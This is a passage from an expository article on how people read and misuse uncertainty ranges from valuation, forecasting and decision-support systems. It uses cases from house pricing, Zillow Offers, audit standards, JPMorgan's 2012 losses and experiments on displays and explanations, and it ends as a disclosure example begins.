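People who set prices and valuations often gain from choosing one end of a range, or have information that the model lacks. A seller may know about a damp basement that is missing from a valuation program's data, and a company's managers may prefer the end of a range that makes profits look higher. A range that is accurate across all houses or loans can mislead when these people decide which deals happen and which numbers to report.

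### Ranges on automated house valuations

An automated valuation model estimates a house's sale price from recent sales nearby and from recorded facts such as floor area and age. Developers usually calculate a range by comparing past estimates with later sale prices and measuring the errors on similar houses. US lenders often receive the result as a forecast standard deviation, which is the standard deviation of the errors as a percentage of the price. If the errors are normally distributed, the 80% range extends 1.28 of these standard deviations either side of the estimate. An estimate of $400,000 with an 80% range of $380,000 to $420,000 therefore implies a forecast standard deviation of 3.9%. Other models predict the 10th and 90th percentiles directly, so their ranges can extend further on one side than the other.

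Many models also give a confidence score, such as 85 out of 100. Each vendor defines its own scale, so an 85 from one can mean larger errors than an 85 from another. A lender can convert a score to an expected error in dollars only by grouping past valuations by score and measuring the errors in each group.

A model is much more accurate when the house is already for sale, largely because it can use the asking price. Zillow has published median errors of about 2% for homes on the market and about 7% for other homes. If the errors are normally distributed, the 80% range around $400,000 is about $385,000 to $415,000 for a home on the market and $347,000 to $453,000 for one that isn't. A range of $380,000 to $420,000 is therefore too narrow for an owner who hasn't yet chosen an asking price, unless the model does unusually well in that neighborhood.

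The range's width matters even more to a lender, who can lose money if the house is worth less than the loan but gains nothing extra if it is worth more. A $320,000 loan is 80% of the $400,000 estimate, 84% of the lower end of the narrow range, and 92% of the lower end of the wide one.

### Anchors and explanations

A listing price can influence even estate agents' valuations of a house. In *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate* (1987), Northcraft and Neale had estate agents and business students tour a house and estimate its value. Everyone received the same information except the listing price, which the researchers varied. For every $10,000 difference in the listing price, the agents' valuations differed by about $4,100 and the students' by about $4,800. A listing price comes from an owner, so the experiment doesn't show how strongly an AI model's estimate would influence agents.

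Automated valuations also have the feedback problem described earlier. If an owner sets the asking price from the model's estimate and the model then uses that price as an input, the two numbers will agree even when both are wrong.

Explanations can also add to a model's influence. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) tested this on 236 people recruited online, using a dataset modeled on the Dutch housing market. The ranges described features of the house, not its price. For example, a participant might read that the AI would have predicted €50,000 less if the living area had been between 90 and 100 square meters. Other groups saw a single value for each feature, scores showing how much each feature mattered, or no explanation.

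In the first part, participants saw the AI's price for each of 20 houses and estimated the true price. Those who saw ranges made smaller errors than those who saw no explanation, but the differences among the three kinds of explanation were not statistically significant. In the second part, participants predicted the AI's price, and none of the explanations helped. In the third part, participants chose for each of 30 houses whether to submit their own estimate or let the AI decide. Those who had seen ranges chose the AI significantly more often than those who had seen no explanation.

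That difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the house's ten features from participants. All the groups then chose the AI more than half the time. Choosing it may have been sensible, since people who can't see some of a house's features have less reason to trust their own estimate. Röber and colleagues didn't vary the model's accuracy, so the study can't show whether ranges would also have led people to choose a bad model. There is reason to suspect they would, because in Gaertig and Simmons's experiments a range increased the persuasiveness of good and bad advice equally.

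### Ranges for investors and farmers

Du, Budescu and colleagues (2011) argue in *The Appeal of Vague Financial Forecasts* that investors don't always share most people's dislike of vagueness when a company forecasts its earnings as a range. Isengildina and Mattos cite a study by Önkal and Bolger in which both providers and users of forecasts preferred prediction intervals to point estimates.

US farm-price forecasts show why this preference needs a check on coverage. The Department of Agriculture publishes price ranges without stating how often they should contain the actual price. According to research that Isengildina and Mattos review, its quarter-ahead ranges from 1982 to 2002 contained the actual price about 48% of the time for broiler chickens, 41% for cattle and 35% for hogs. Monthly ranges contained it 36% to 82% of the time for corn and 59% to 89% for soybeans, depending on the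 month of the forecast. These ranges can't strictly be called too narrow, because they claim no particular coverage, but a hog farmer who treated one as an 80% range would have been badly misled.

The misses were also split unevenly above and below the ranges for corn, soybeans and wheat. Several ranges failed a statistical test that assumed equal misses on both sides, but passed once the test allowed for the imbalance. A farmer deciding whether to wait or lock in a price before harvest has reason to look at the misses below the range separately, because those are the ones that cost a farmer who waits.

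Isengildina and Mattos conclude from their experiment with an imaginary share that the students cared more about whether a range contained the final price than about how wide it was. But the students knew that price, whereas a farmer can judge a range only by its width until the harvest is over.

### When sellers know more than the model

A company that makes offers from a valuation model faces a different problem, because sellers decide which offers to accept. Suppose the model values 100 houses at $400,000 each, with a calibrated 80% range of $380,000 to $420,000 and normally distributed errors. The company offers $390,000 for each house, for an apparent margin of $10,000. Each seller knows exactly what their house is worth and accepts only if it is worth no more than the offer.

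About 26 sellers accept. Of their houses, 16 are worth between $380,000 and $390,000, and 10 are worth less than $380,000. The ranges therefore cover about 62% of the purchased houses, compared with 80% of all the houses. The average purchase is worth about $380,600, so the company loses about $9,400 per house. Offering $380,000 instead would cut purchases to 10, and the company would still lose about $7,400 on each.

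Real sellers know less than this, and many will take a lower price for a quick and certain sale. The table shows what happens if they accept $390,000 for any house worth up to $410,000, and what happens if the model's errors are also twice as large as its range implies.

| Errors | Sellers accept if the house is worth | Share who accept | Coverage among purchases | Average value | Result per house |
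|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | up to $390,000 | 26% | 62% | $380,600 | −$9,400 |
| As stated | up to $410,000 | 74% | 86% | $393,100 | +$3,100 |
| Twice as large | up to $410,000 | 63% | 58% | $381,100 | −$8,900 |

When the ranges are accurate, the company makes a small gross profit, before repair and resale costs, because sellers are willing to take less. It loses money on the same offers if the ranges are half as wide as they should be. The $400,000 estimate is right on average in both cases, so a company that checked only the average error across all houses would miss the problem.

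The company can fix this by keeping a separate record for the houses it buys. It needs to lower its estimate as well as widen its range, because widening the range equally on both sides would restore coverage but leave the midpoint too high. In the first row of the table, the estimate is about $19,400 above the average value of the purchases.

### Zillow's home-buying business

Zillow used a pricing model to buy houses, which it repaired and resold through a business called Zillow Offers. On November 2, 2021, it announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its staff. In the third quarter, it wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had bought homes for more than it now expected to sell them for. The write-down averaged about $31,000 for each of the roughly 9,800 homes it owned at the end of September. Zillow expected to lose a further $240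 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had already agreed to buy.

Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, told shareholders that home prices had been far less predictable than the company expected, which implies that its range for future prices was too narrow. Zillow had to predict what a house would sell for several months later, after repairs, and a range for today's price doesn't account for changes in the market during those months. But the company's public explanation didn't include how often actual prices fell within its ranges, so outsiders can't tell how much of the loss came from overly narrow ranges and how much from a biased estimate.

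Buying many houses offers little protection against a change in the market. Suppose each estimate has a standard deviation of $15,600, as in the example above. If the errors on 9,800 houses were independent, the total error would have a standard deviation of only about $1.5 million. If half the variance came from a market movement that affected every house, the standard deviation would be about $108 million. A company could therefore have a calibrated range for each house and still greatly underestimate the risk of owning all of them.

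Other decisions made the error more expensive. Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter, more than twice as many as in the second, and sold only 3,032, just as the rise in prices was slowing. In October it stopped signing new purchase contracts because it lacked the workers to repair the homes it already had, and repair delays leave more time for prices to move. Shareholders alleged in a lawsuit that the company had also raised its offers above the model's figures to win more houses. If so, better ranges would not have prevented that part of the loss unless managers had used them to limit offers.

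### The auditor's range

When a company reports a value that nobody can observe, such as the losses it expects on its loans, its managers choose one number and an auditor judges whether it is reasonable. The international auditing standard ISA 540 allows the auditor to test the managers' method, check what happened after the accounting date, or develop a separate point estimate or range. New Zealand's version, XRB's *Auditing Accounting Estimates and Related Disclosures* (2018), requires the range to include only amounts that the auditor considers reasonable and can support with evidence. The auditor's range therefore has no stated confidence level. It resembles a recommended range more than a prediction interval because it shows which numbers the managers may report.

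*Application and Other Explanatory Material*, from the AUASB's Australian version of the auditing standard, explains how an auditor uses a range. The auditor is likely to gather evidence that both ends are reasonable, and that evidence supports the amounts in between. If management's figure is outside the range, the misstatement is the distance from that figure to the nearest end.

The width of a range can determine whether an auditor finds a misstatement, and how large it is. Suppose a bank sets aside $100 million for bad loans. An auditor with a point estimate of $130 million would find a misstatement of $30 million. With a range of $110 million to $150 million, the misstatement is only $10 million, because it is measured from the nearest end of the range. With a range of $95 million to $165 million, there is none, although both ranges have a midpoint of $130 million. For someone setting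 a dose or a load, a range that is too narrow is usually the greater danger, but in an audit, a range that is too wide can lead the auditor to accept a misstated figure.

Auditors can't solve this by insisting on narrow ranges, because some values are too uncertain. *The Importance of Quantifying Uncertainty* (Eilifsen et al., 2017) notes that the uncertainty in some reported numbers is several times the auditor's materiality threshold, the size of error that could affect a reader's decisions. AUASB accepts that ranges this wide can be appropriate, especially in banking and insurance. It advises auditors to reconsider whether they have enough evidence for the amounts in the range, and to pay more attention to what the company discloses about the uncertainty.

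Another safeguard is to look at several estimates together. The AUASB treats managers' estimates as a possible sign of bias if each is reasonable but they consistently fall toward the end of the range that favors the company. If eight independent estimates were each equally likely to fall in either half of its range, all eight would fall in the favorable half about 0.4% of the time.

Auditors seem to apply the nearest-end rule as written. *The Effects of Uncertainty and Disclosure on Auditors' Fair Value Materiality Decisions* (2014) reports that auditors sized adjustments by comparing the company's value with the nearest end of their own range, not its midpoint. An earlier version of the research, Griffin's 2010 dissertation, found that auditors were most likely to require an adjustment when a value was both more subjective and more imprecise. In a rule filing with the SEC, the US securities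 regulator, the board that oversees auditors warned that auditors could anchor on management's estimates and give too much weight to evidence that confirms those estimates.

### When an AI contradicts the managers

Auditors may anchor more on management's number when the contrary evidence comes from an AI. Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Man Versus Machine*, found that auditors proposed smaller adjustments when the same contrary evidence came from their firm's AI system instead of a human specialist. According to an earlier working paper on the experiment, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, the participants were 170 audit seniors from the four largest accounting firms, with about four years' experience on average. They reviewed a fictional bank whose allowance for loan losses appeared to be $28 million too low.

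The disagreement came from the value of the property securing the loans. The audit firm had used three price indices to update old appraisals, and the bank had used only the two that gave the highest values. Half the participants read that the bank applied its indices in a uniform, structured way, and the other half read that it relied on the judgment of its loan officers, who reached the same values. The table shows the average adjustment auditors proposed.

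| Source of the contrary evidence | Structured method at the bank | Judgment of loan officers |
|---|---|---|
| Human specialist | $19.8 million | $22.1 million |
| AI system | $11.2 million | $19.9 million |

When the bank used a structured method, auditors proposed 40% of the full $28 million adjustment if the contradicting evidence came from an AI, compared with 71% if it came from a human specialist. When the bank relied on judgment, the source made no clear difference. Auditors rated the bank's evidence as better when its method was structured, whether the AI or the specialist contradicted it, but this higher rating led them to propose smaller adjustments only when the contradiction came from the AI. Yet a uniform method that leaves out the least favorable index is as biased as loan officers who reach the same values by judgment.

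The gap between the AI and the human specialist under the structured method is unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence that the gap depends on the bank's method is weaker, because that result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers included 29 participants who had misremembered key details. Only 4% of participants had used an AI system on an audit, so auditors today may respond differently.

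The evidence in this experiment was a single figure, and a range might make the problem worse. If the AI had put the shortfall at $18 million to $38 million, the misstatement under the nearest-end rule would be $18 million even if the auditor trusted the AI completely. An auditor who already wanted to discount the AI could easily use the rule to justify doing so.

A fuller explanation may help more. Commerford and Holman (2022), in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, gave 98 audit managers a similar case about an insurer's reserve for claims. When the explanation of the evidence was brief, the managers proposed smaller adjustments if the evidence came from an AI than if it came from a human specialist. A more specific explanation raised the adjustments based on the AI's evidence and lowered those based on the human's, so that the two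 were about the same. This suggests that auditors had been trusting the human specialist too readily and the AI too little.

How an AI is described can also affect how auditors use it when the future is uncertain. In *Reliance on Algorithmic Estimates*, Ulla and Commerford (2023) asked 100 experienced auditors to review an oil and gas company's valuation of a drilling patent. Their firm's algorithm implied that the company should reduce the value by a further $10.5 million. Participants also saw four forecasts of natural gas prices, which either diverged widely or stayed close together around the same yearly averages. Some participants read that the algorithm learned from new data, and others read that its rules were fixed.

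| Spread of the price forecasts | Learning algorithm | Fixed algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Wide | $6.59 million | $4.97 million |
| Narrow | $5.74 million | $6.73 million |

When the spread was wide, auditors proposed larger adjustments if they believed that the algorithm could learn. The difference of $1.62 million was only marginally significant, even on a one-sided test (p = .06). A second experiment, with 145 online participants who had business degrees, found the same pattern when it measured the weight of advice. Neither experiment tested whether the learning algorithm was more accurate. Ulla points out in a Gies College of Business article (2025) that a firm's description of a system can significantly influence how people rely on it. An auditor should ask how well the system has performed in volatile periods, since the word "learning" doesn't establish that.

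Managers can also resist an AI's evidence, because they decide whether to record the adjustment an auditor proposes. Goizueta Business School's *#Expert Research* describes an experiment in which senior financial managers considered a proposed cut to a patent's value. *How do financial executives respond to the use of artificial intelligence* reports in its abstract that managers whose own companies used AI recorded larger adjustments when the auditor used it as well. The auditor's use of AI did not affect the adjustments other managers recorded.

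Banks already use AI to update the value of property that secures loans, according to accounting advisers quoted in Thomson Reuters' *Banks are using AI to review loans* (2026). That value was the input in dispute in Commerford and colleagues' experiment. The advisers say banks typically don't use AI to decide how much to set aside for losses (the allowance). If the property values come with ranges, errors that they share across thousands of loans will carry through to the allowance, as they did across the houses in Zillow's inventory.

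### JPMorgan's loss threshold

In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts that pay out according to whether companies default on their debts. Its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, made the trades. This account draws on the bank's 2013 review and a US Senate subcommittee report from the same year. The bank measured the office's risk with value at risk, a threshold that daily losses should exceed on only one day in 20. The threshold is one end of a range, and it came from a conventional statistical model, not an AI.

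In January 2012, the office's value at risk exceeded a limit that applied to the whole bank. At the end of the month, the bank adopted a new model that cut the figure from $132 million to $66 million, which ended the breach. The new model ran on spreadsheets into which staff copied data by hand. One formula divided a change in rates by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average, which probably halved the measured volatility. In May, the bank returned to the old model and raised the office's average value at risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

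The narrower threshold removed a reason to stop enlarging the portfolio, whose net size grew from $51 billion at the start of the year to $157 billion by the end of March. A correct figure would have kept the office close to its limit or above it, and managers might then have had to reduce the positions or openly approve the extra risk.

But even the old model was far from adequate. On April 10, the portfolio lost about $400 million. If daily losses followed a normal distribution and exceeded $129 million one day in 20, a loss that large would occur on fewer than one day in a million. The positions had become so large that the bank couldn't sell them without moving the market, and a model based on ordinary daily price changes doesn't account for that effect.

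Managers had other warnings. The office exceeded its risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of the year. Another of the bank's models projected a possible loss of $6.3 billion over a year, close to the eventual total. The office's head of market risk wrote that such figures looked like "garbage". The new threshold helped the portfolio grow, but it can't explain why managers ignored the measures that were still working.

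The traders also hid losses by choosing prices within a range. Dealers quote one price at which they will buy a derivative and a higher one at which they will sell it, and the office had normally valued its positions near the midpoint. From late January, it increasingly used whichever end made its losses look smaller. By mid-March, its valuations differed from the midpoints by a total of $432 million. An internal review in May accepted the valuations, largely because they lay within the dealers' quotes. In July the bank reduced its reported first-quarter profit by $459 million after tax because it was no longer confident that the traders had valued the positions in good faith. Each price might have passed a check against its own range, but AUASB tells auditors to look for consistently favorable choices like the ones these traders made.

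## Designing the display

A display can cause a mistake by leaving something out. The Red River outlook gave two heights without the chance of exceeding either, and the radiotherapy program drew error bars that a doctor could easily misread. A designer must decide whether to show uncertainty, how and when to show it, and how to explain it. Most experiments on these choices used students or online volunteers in quick tasks with little at stake, so they are a better guide to how displays fail than to how professionals will perform.

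### Whether to show uncertainty

Showing an AI's uncertainty can improve decisions more than showing its answer alone, but the measured gain is small. In the first experiment in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2024), 445 people recruited online each judged 40 cases, such as whether a student would pass a class. Some had no help, some saw an AI's prediction, and others saw the prediction with a picture of its probability. The AI was right in about 76% to 88% of cases, depending on the dataset. Seeing the prediction greatly improved people's accuracy, and seeing the probability as well added a smaller gain that barely reached statistical significance (p = .049). People who saw the probability were also better at judging when they were right, and took about as long to decide.

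Real systems may not do as well, because Marusich and colleagues knew the correct answers when they prepared the probabilities. They made 100 slightly altered copies of each case, ran the model on all of them, and used the correct answers to choose and check the results. They write that without those answers this method would be "reckless and naive".

Their check is also weaker than it looks. They found that the model was right when its average squared error on a case was below about 0.25 and wrong when it was above. But in a two-way choice, a model is right whenever it gives the true answer a probability above 50%, which almost by definition puts the squared error below 0.25. A model that was always 99% sure and often wrong would therefore pass this check too.

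The participants had the same information as the AI, and only 7 of the 148 who saw probabilities were more accurate than it, compared with 2 of the 150 who saw predictions alone. A doctor or engineer with information the system lacks might gain more from a display of uncertainty, but the experiment didn't test that.

*The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non-Expert Users* (Savelli and Joslyn, 2013) compared single temperature forecasts with forecasts that included an 80% prediction interval. People who saw only the single number expected a wider spread of temperatures than people who saw the interval. Readers who aren't given a range may therefore imagine their own instead of treating the number as certain. The interval also helped people decide when to issue a freeze warning.

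Everyone has seen weather forecasts turn out wrong, but a patient asking about a drug may have no idea how far off a dose could be. Even for weather, *Communication of uncertainty in temperature forecasts* reports that tables and bar graphs of uncertainty helped students choose the most probable outcome on average but did harm in some cases.

### Dots, curves and bars

A quantile dotplot lets readers count dots instead of judging an area or a length, as they must with a curve or a bar. The program divides its predicted distribution into, for example, 20 equally likely slices and draws one dot for each, so that each dot represents a 5% chance. It stacks dots that fall close together. If a plot of a bus's predicted arrival time has two of its 20 dots before the 8-minute mark, the bus has about a 10% chance of arriving within 8 minutes.

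*When (ish) is My Bus?* (Kay, Kola and colleagues, 2016) introduced the quantile dotplot and tested it on 541 people, most of whom already used a bus-tracking app. The test measured how well people estimated probabilities, not what they decided. With 20 dots, their estimates were about 1.15 times as precise as with a density curve, but still had a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points when the true probability was 50%. With 100 dots the advantage disappeared, perhaps because people stopped counting.

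Dots also improved decisions. In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018), 408 online workers chose when to go to a bus stop, up to 40 times each. They earned money for time spent at home or at their destination and lost money for time spent waiting. By the last trial, people who saw 50-dot plots made choices worth 97% of the best possible average payoff, about 5 percentage points more than those who saw a single arrival time. Their choices were also more consistent. A curve showing the chance of still catching the bus at each minute worked nearly as well. A bar marking the 50% and 95% ranges did worse than either.

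In the second experiment by Marusich and colleagues, 600 people saw either a single probability or a spread of probabilities, drawn with a needle or with dots. Accuracy was about the same for all four combinations. Every participant saw some form of uncertainty, so this experiment can't confirm the first one's finding that people did better when shown uncertainty than when shown predictions alone.

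Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. Someone choosing between "pass" and "fail" only needs to know which is more likely, and a needle shows this as well as dots do. If an AI gives "pass" a 70% chance, the best answer is "pass" whether its estimates run from 60% to 80% or from 69% to 71%, so showing the spread doesn't help. A bus rider, however, picks a time on a continuous scale, and the best time depends on how quickly the chance of missing the bus rises. Some displays show this much more clearly than others.

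The display format is likely to matter when people choose a dose, a load or a price, because these choices are more like catching a bus. But the riders saw the outcome of every choice immediately and improved with practice, whereas an engineer may wait decades to find out whether a design load was high enough.

Dots also work poorly for rare events. The smallest chance a reader can count is 5% with 20 dots and 2% with 50, which is just enough to show the chance of exceeding a 50-year snow load. A chance of one in 1,000 would need 1,000 dots, and Kay and colleagues found no benefit even at 100. For events that rare, a written probability is more practical.

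### Mistaking uncertainty for something else

Many people who saw Savelli and Joslyn's forecasts as a picture didn't realize that it showed uncertainty. The picture was a bracket around the forecast temperature. A key explained that the ends marked the 80% range, but 36% of participants took the top for the daytime high and the bottom for the nighttime low, which they expected to see because weather websites often show them.

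*Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* (Joslyn and Savelli, 2021) describes several redesigns. The researchers used broken lines and blurred ends, moved the key inside the forecast, drew a separate line joining the real high and low, and replaced the bracket with a plus-or-minus figure. People kept making the mistake at about the same rate. When the researchers removed the picture and wrote the range out in words, 94% of participants identified the high and low correctly, and their decisions were as good as with the bracket.

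Experts make similar mistakes. Joslyn and Savelli cite a study in which professional forecasters looked at a map colored by the probability of rain. A third of them thought a deeper red meant more rain rather than a greater chance of rain.

People who are used to seeing pairs of numbers in their work can easily misread an AI-supplied range in the same way. A nurse could read "40 to 60 mg" as a starting dose and a maximum dose. An engineer could read "0.8 to 1.4 kPa" as the lightest and heaviest possible loads, much as people at Grand Forks read the two river heights.

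Stating the chance that a value will fall outside the range may help. In an earlier weather study, fewer people misread "70% chance of rain" when the forecast added "30% chance of no rain". The equivalent for a snow load would be "the load exceeds 1.4 kPa in one year in 20", which would make 1.4 kPa hard to mistake for the maximum.

These results seem to favor text, while the bus experiment favored dots. Practice may explain the difference. Bus riders used the same display up to 40 times, and in a related temperature study people misread the bracket less often after the first trial. Having the experimenter read the key aloud did not produce the same improvement. Text is therefore the safer choice for a patient or home seller who will see a range once, while a hospital pharmacist who uses a dosing program every day has time to learn a dotplot.

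### A range, a set or a probability

Even a reader who fully understands a range may not know how to act on it. Hullman and colleagues argue this about prediction sets, the lists of options that conformal methods produce. A guarantee that 95% of sets contain the right option doesn't determine which option to choose.

Suppose a drug comes in doses of 40, 50 and 60 mg. Half of all patients need 40, a third need 50 and a sixth need 60. For one patient, a program gives the set "50 or 60" with 95% coverage. Harm is proportional to the error, and a dose too low does 1.5 times as much harm as one too high by the same amount. The first three rows of the table show ways of using the set alone, and the last two show what the program's probabilities might be.

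| What the doctor goes by | Chance of needing 40, 50 and 60 mg | Best dose |
|---|---|---|
| The usual proportions of patients, adjusted to 95% inside the set | 5%, 63%, 32% | 50 mg |
| Both doses in the set equally likely, 40 mg ruled out | 0%, 50%, 50% | 60 mg |
| The worst case within the set | Not used | 60 mg |
| Calibrated probabilities, first possibility | 4%, 90%, 6% | 50 mg |
| Calibrated probabilities, second possibility | 5%, 45%, 50% | 60 mg |

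A program could print "50 or 60" in either of the last two cases, although the best doses differ. For someone who wants to limit the worst outcome, the best way to use a set is to guard against the worst case. For someone who wants the least harm on average, the set alone isn't enough to determine the best choice, but calibrated probabilities are, as long as the doctor has no relevant information that the program lacks.

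Sets can still be useful for narrowing a long list. Hullman and colleagues cite an experiment in which people labeled images more accurately when they had to choose from the set, and interviews in which clinicians described using sets to rule out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous. But designers who judge a display only by its coverage may miss whether it improves decisions. Hullman and colleagues suggest prioritizing the usefulness of the decision, then maximizing coverage.

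When a decision depends on a limit, the most useful number is often the chance of crossing it. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, describes weather precautions as a choice between paying a certain cost and risking a loss. If a precaution costs C and fully prevents a loss of L, it is worth taking on average when the chance of the loss exceeds C/L. For example, strengthening a roof for $20,000 to prevent $1 million of damage is worthwhile if the chance of that damage is above 2%. A predicted load range of 0.8 to 1.4 kPa doesn't give the reader that chance.

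A program that recommends an action may lead to worse decisions than one that shows probabilities. Kay and colleagues describe an experiment by Joslyn and LeClerc in which people decided whether to salt roads before a possible frost. Those who saw probabilities made better decisions than those who were told the best action. Kay and colleagues suggest that people lose trust in such advice after it leads to a few unnecessary precautions, while a probability shows why the precaution was reasonable.

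There is little evidence that a threshold probability works better than a picture of the whole distribution. In a study of shipping decisions, reviewed by Joslyn and Savelli, people made much the same choices whether they saw "30% chance of ice >1 m thick" or one of three kinds of graph. Small probabilities may also have little effect. In two tornado studies, probability maps led to more protective action than ordinary warnings mainly where the chance of a tornado was above 50% or 60%. Engineers work with chances of 2% or less, so a display should put the acceptable limit next to the estimated chance.

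A fixed threshold suits only some users. In the Fernandes experiment, some bus riders read that the bus had a 60%, 85% or 99% chance of arriving after a given time. The 60% and 99% versions worked nearly as well as a display of 20 dots, but the 85% version was little better than showing no uncertainty. Fernandes and colleagues see no reason to think that 60% or 99% would always work better, because the best level depends on the consequences of missing the bus. A program that lets users enter their own threshold avoids this problem.

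### Before or after the user's own estimate

A number seen early tends to have more influence than one seen late. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports an experiment in which people made eight numerical estimates after seeing an anchor, a number that can pull estimates toward it. Their estimates moved an average of 51% of the way from the anchor to the true value when the anchor came before the background information, and 68% when it came after. The experiment used classic psychological anchors, not AI advice, so the effect could be larger or smaller for a dosing program. The result still suggests showing the patient's chart or the building's details before the AI's range.

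A stronger measure is to require users to make an estimate before they see the range, as the radiotherapy study did. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, reports that making people think before they accept AI advice can reduce over-reliance. But the AI can still influence people who have made their own estimate. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made an assessment before seeing the AI's, then gave the two roughly equal weight in their final answers. The AI's influence grew under time pressure, which is when a required first estimate is hardest to enforce.

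People may also keep their first answer because they feel sure of it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies. In the first, 27 students answered visual puzzles, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. When the two answers differed, the least confident students switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time, and the most confident did so 36% of the time. This difference makes sense only if the confident students were right more often.

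None of these experiments compared the two orders using AI-supplied ranges. Requiring a first estimate makes the most sense for someone who can form a reasonable one, such as an experienced engineer. A patient with no idea of a safe dose would have to guess, and that guess would become an anchor.

### Whether to add an explanation

Explanations can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In that first study, the students' accuracy rose from 37% to about 50% when they saw the AI's answer. They then saw either a written explanation from a language model or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had most influenced the AI. Their accuracy didn't improve further, but their average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

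The other two studies compared explanations with probabilities. Cohen and colleagues gave 100 students ten visual puzzles and another 80 students ten logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance exam. Each group of 20 students saw one kind of support, except for one group that solved the puzzles unaided. In each set, the AI was right on six questions and wrong on four. The table shows how often students answered correctly when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

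| Shown with the AI's answer | Puzzles: AI right | Puzzles: AI wrong | Logic: AI right | Logic: AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

On the puzzles, probabilities seemed to help students recover from the AI's errors, but the differences among the kinds of support, which included heatmaps, were not statistically significant (p = .055). On the logic questions, students who saw the language model's explanations got 72.5% right overall, compared with 55.5% for explanations written by human experts, 48.5% for the AI's answer alone and 47.0% for probabilities. Students did better with the language model's explanations than with each of the others, and these differences were statistically significant.

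The studies don't show that explanations are generally better for verbal problems and probabilities for visual ones. In the puzzle study, the explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the probabilities from a specialized image model, so the two groups saw different AI errors. In the logic study, the AI often gave very high probabilities to its wrong answers, so the probabilities were a poor warning of errors. Students could also check a written argument against the text of a logic question more easily than against a visual pattern.

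The best form of support also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If we take the puzzle figures at face value, probabilities give higher overall accuracy than explanations when the AI is right 60% of the time. Explanations would give higher accuracy once the AI is right more than about 72% of the time, because following its correct answers then adds more to accuracy than catching its rarer errors. But if those errors are dangerous doses, catching them may matter more than overall accuracy.

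Probabilities can also direct people's attention to the cases that need it. Cohen and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the system had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top option was far more probable than the next, and used the student's answer otherwise. Accuracy on the puzzles would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for the students who saw the probabilities. They calculated this afterward from the same students' answers, so the rule needs a fresh test. A program that gives ranges could similarly flag a case for review whenever a safety limit falls inside the range or near either end.

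No study here tested explanations of a numerical range, but the logic study suggests choosing explanations that users can check. For a snow load estimate, a list of the weather stations and years of data used would let an engineer notice that the nearest station is in a valley. A fluent account of how the program reached its answer might only make the engineer more confident in it.

### Redesigning one display

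Suppose a program reports the snow load on a roof as:

> 1.1 kPa (0.8 to 1.4)

An engineer wants to know whether an existing roof, with a characteristic load of 1.5 kPa, still meets a code that allows a 2% chance of exceeding that load in any year. The program's prediction follows the long-tailed Gumbel distribution from the earlier snow example. Redesigning the display takes five steps.

1. **Name the quantity.** The range is for the heaviest load in one year, with no safety factor included. Without this label, an engineer might mistake it for a range for the 50-year load.

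2. **State the level and what lies outside.** The display should call this a 90% range and add that one year in 20 is heavier than 1.4 kPa.

3. **Correct the middle value.** The 1.1 kPa is only the midpoint. For a Gumbel distribution with this range, the heaviest load is equally likely to be above or below 1.0 kPa.

4. **Add the threshold and the chance of exceeding it.** For a Gumbel distribution, the chance of exceeding a load x is

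   P = 1 − exp(−exp(−(x − m)/b))

   where m sets the distribution's position and b its spread. The 90% range gives m = 0.962 and b = 0.1475. At 1.5 kPa, (1.5 − 0.962)/0.1475 is about 3.65, and P is about 2.6%. A normal distribution with the same range would give 1.4%, so the roof would pass under one shape and fail under the other. The program should therefore calculate the chance from its full prediction.

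5. **Let the engineer go first.** The program can show the site details and ask for an estimate before revealing its own. It should also let the engineer change the threshold.

The finished display might read:

> **Heaviest snow load on this roof in one year, with no safety factor**
>
> Middle estimate: 1.0 kPa
>
> 90% range: 0.8 to 1.4 kPa. One year in 20 is heavier than 1.4 kPa.
>
> Design threshold: 1.5 kPa
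>
> Chance of exceeding the threshold: 2.6% a year. The code allows 2%.
>
> Load with a 2% yearly chance of being exceeded: 1.54 kPa

The last line shows how far the roof falls short, but the display still depends on the quality of the prediction. If the true spread were twice as large around the same middle estimate, the yearly chance of exceeding 1.5 kPa would be about 13%, not 2.6%. A precise-looking percentage could then mislead the engineer more than the original range would, so the engineer also needs to know how accurate the program's past predictions have been.

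Nobody has tested this wording. Joslyn and Savelli recommend asking people what a display means before mentioning uncertainty, and showing each person only one version, because people can learn from the first version how to read the next. A designer could show the old display to one group of engineers and the new one to another, and ask both groups what 1.4 kPa means. If engineers who see the new display still call 1.4 kPa the heaviest possible load, the second step needs different words.

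## Disclosing what a range is worth

The redesigned snow load display still doesn't show the program's track record, which an engineer needs. Suppliers are often best placed to provide one, because they can compare thousands of past ranges with what happened. But people who learn that a system is overconfident don't necessarily use it better. The rules in medicine, engineering and finance also rarely require suppliers to publish a track record.

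### The contents of a disclosure

A user needs to know what quantity the range is for, its stated level, how often past ranges contained the true value and in how many cases, which population those cases came from, what the range leaves out, and when the supplier last checked it. All of this fits in 60 words for HomeRange, an invented valuation program:

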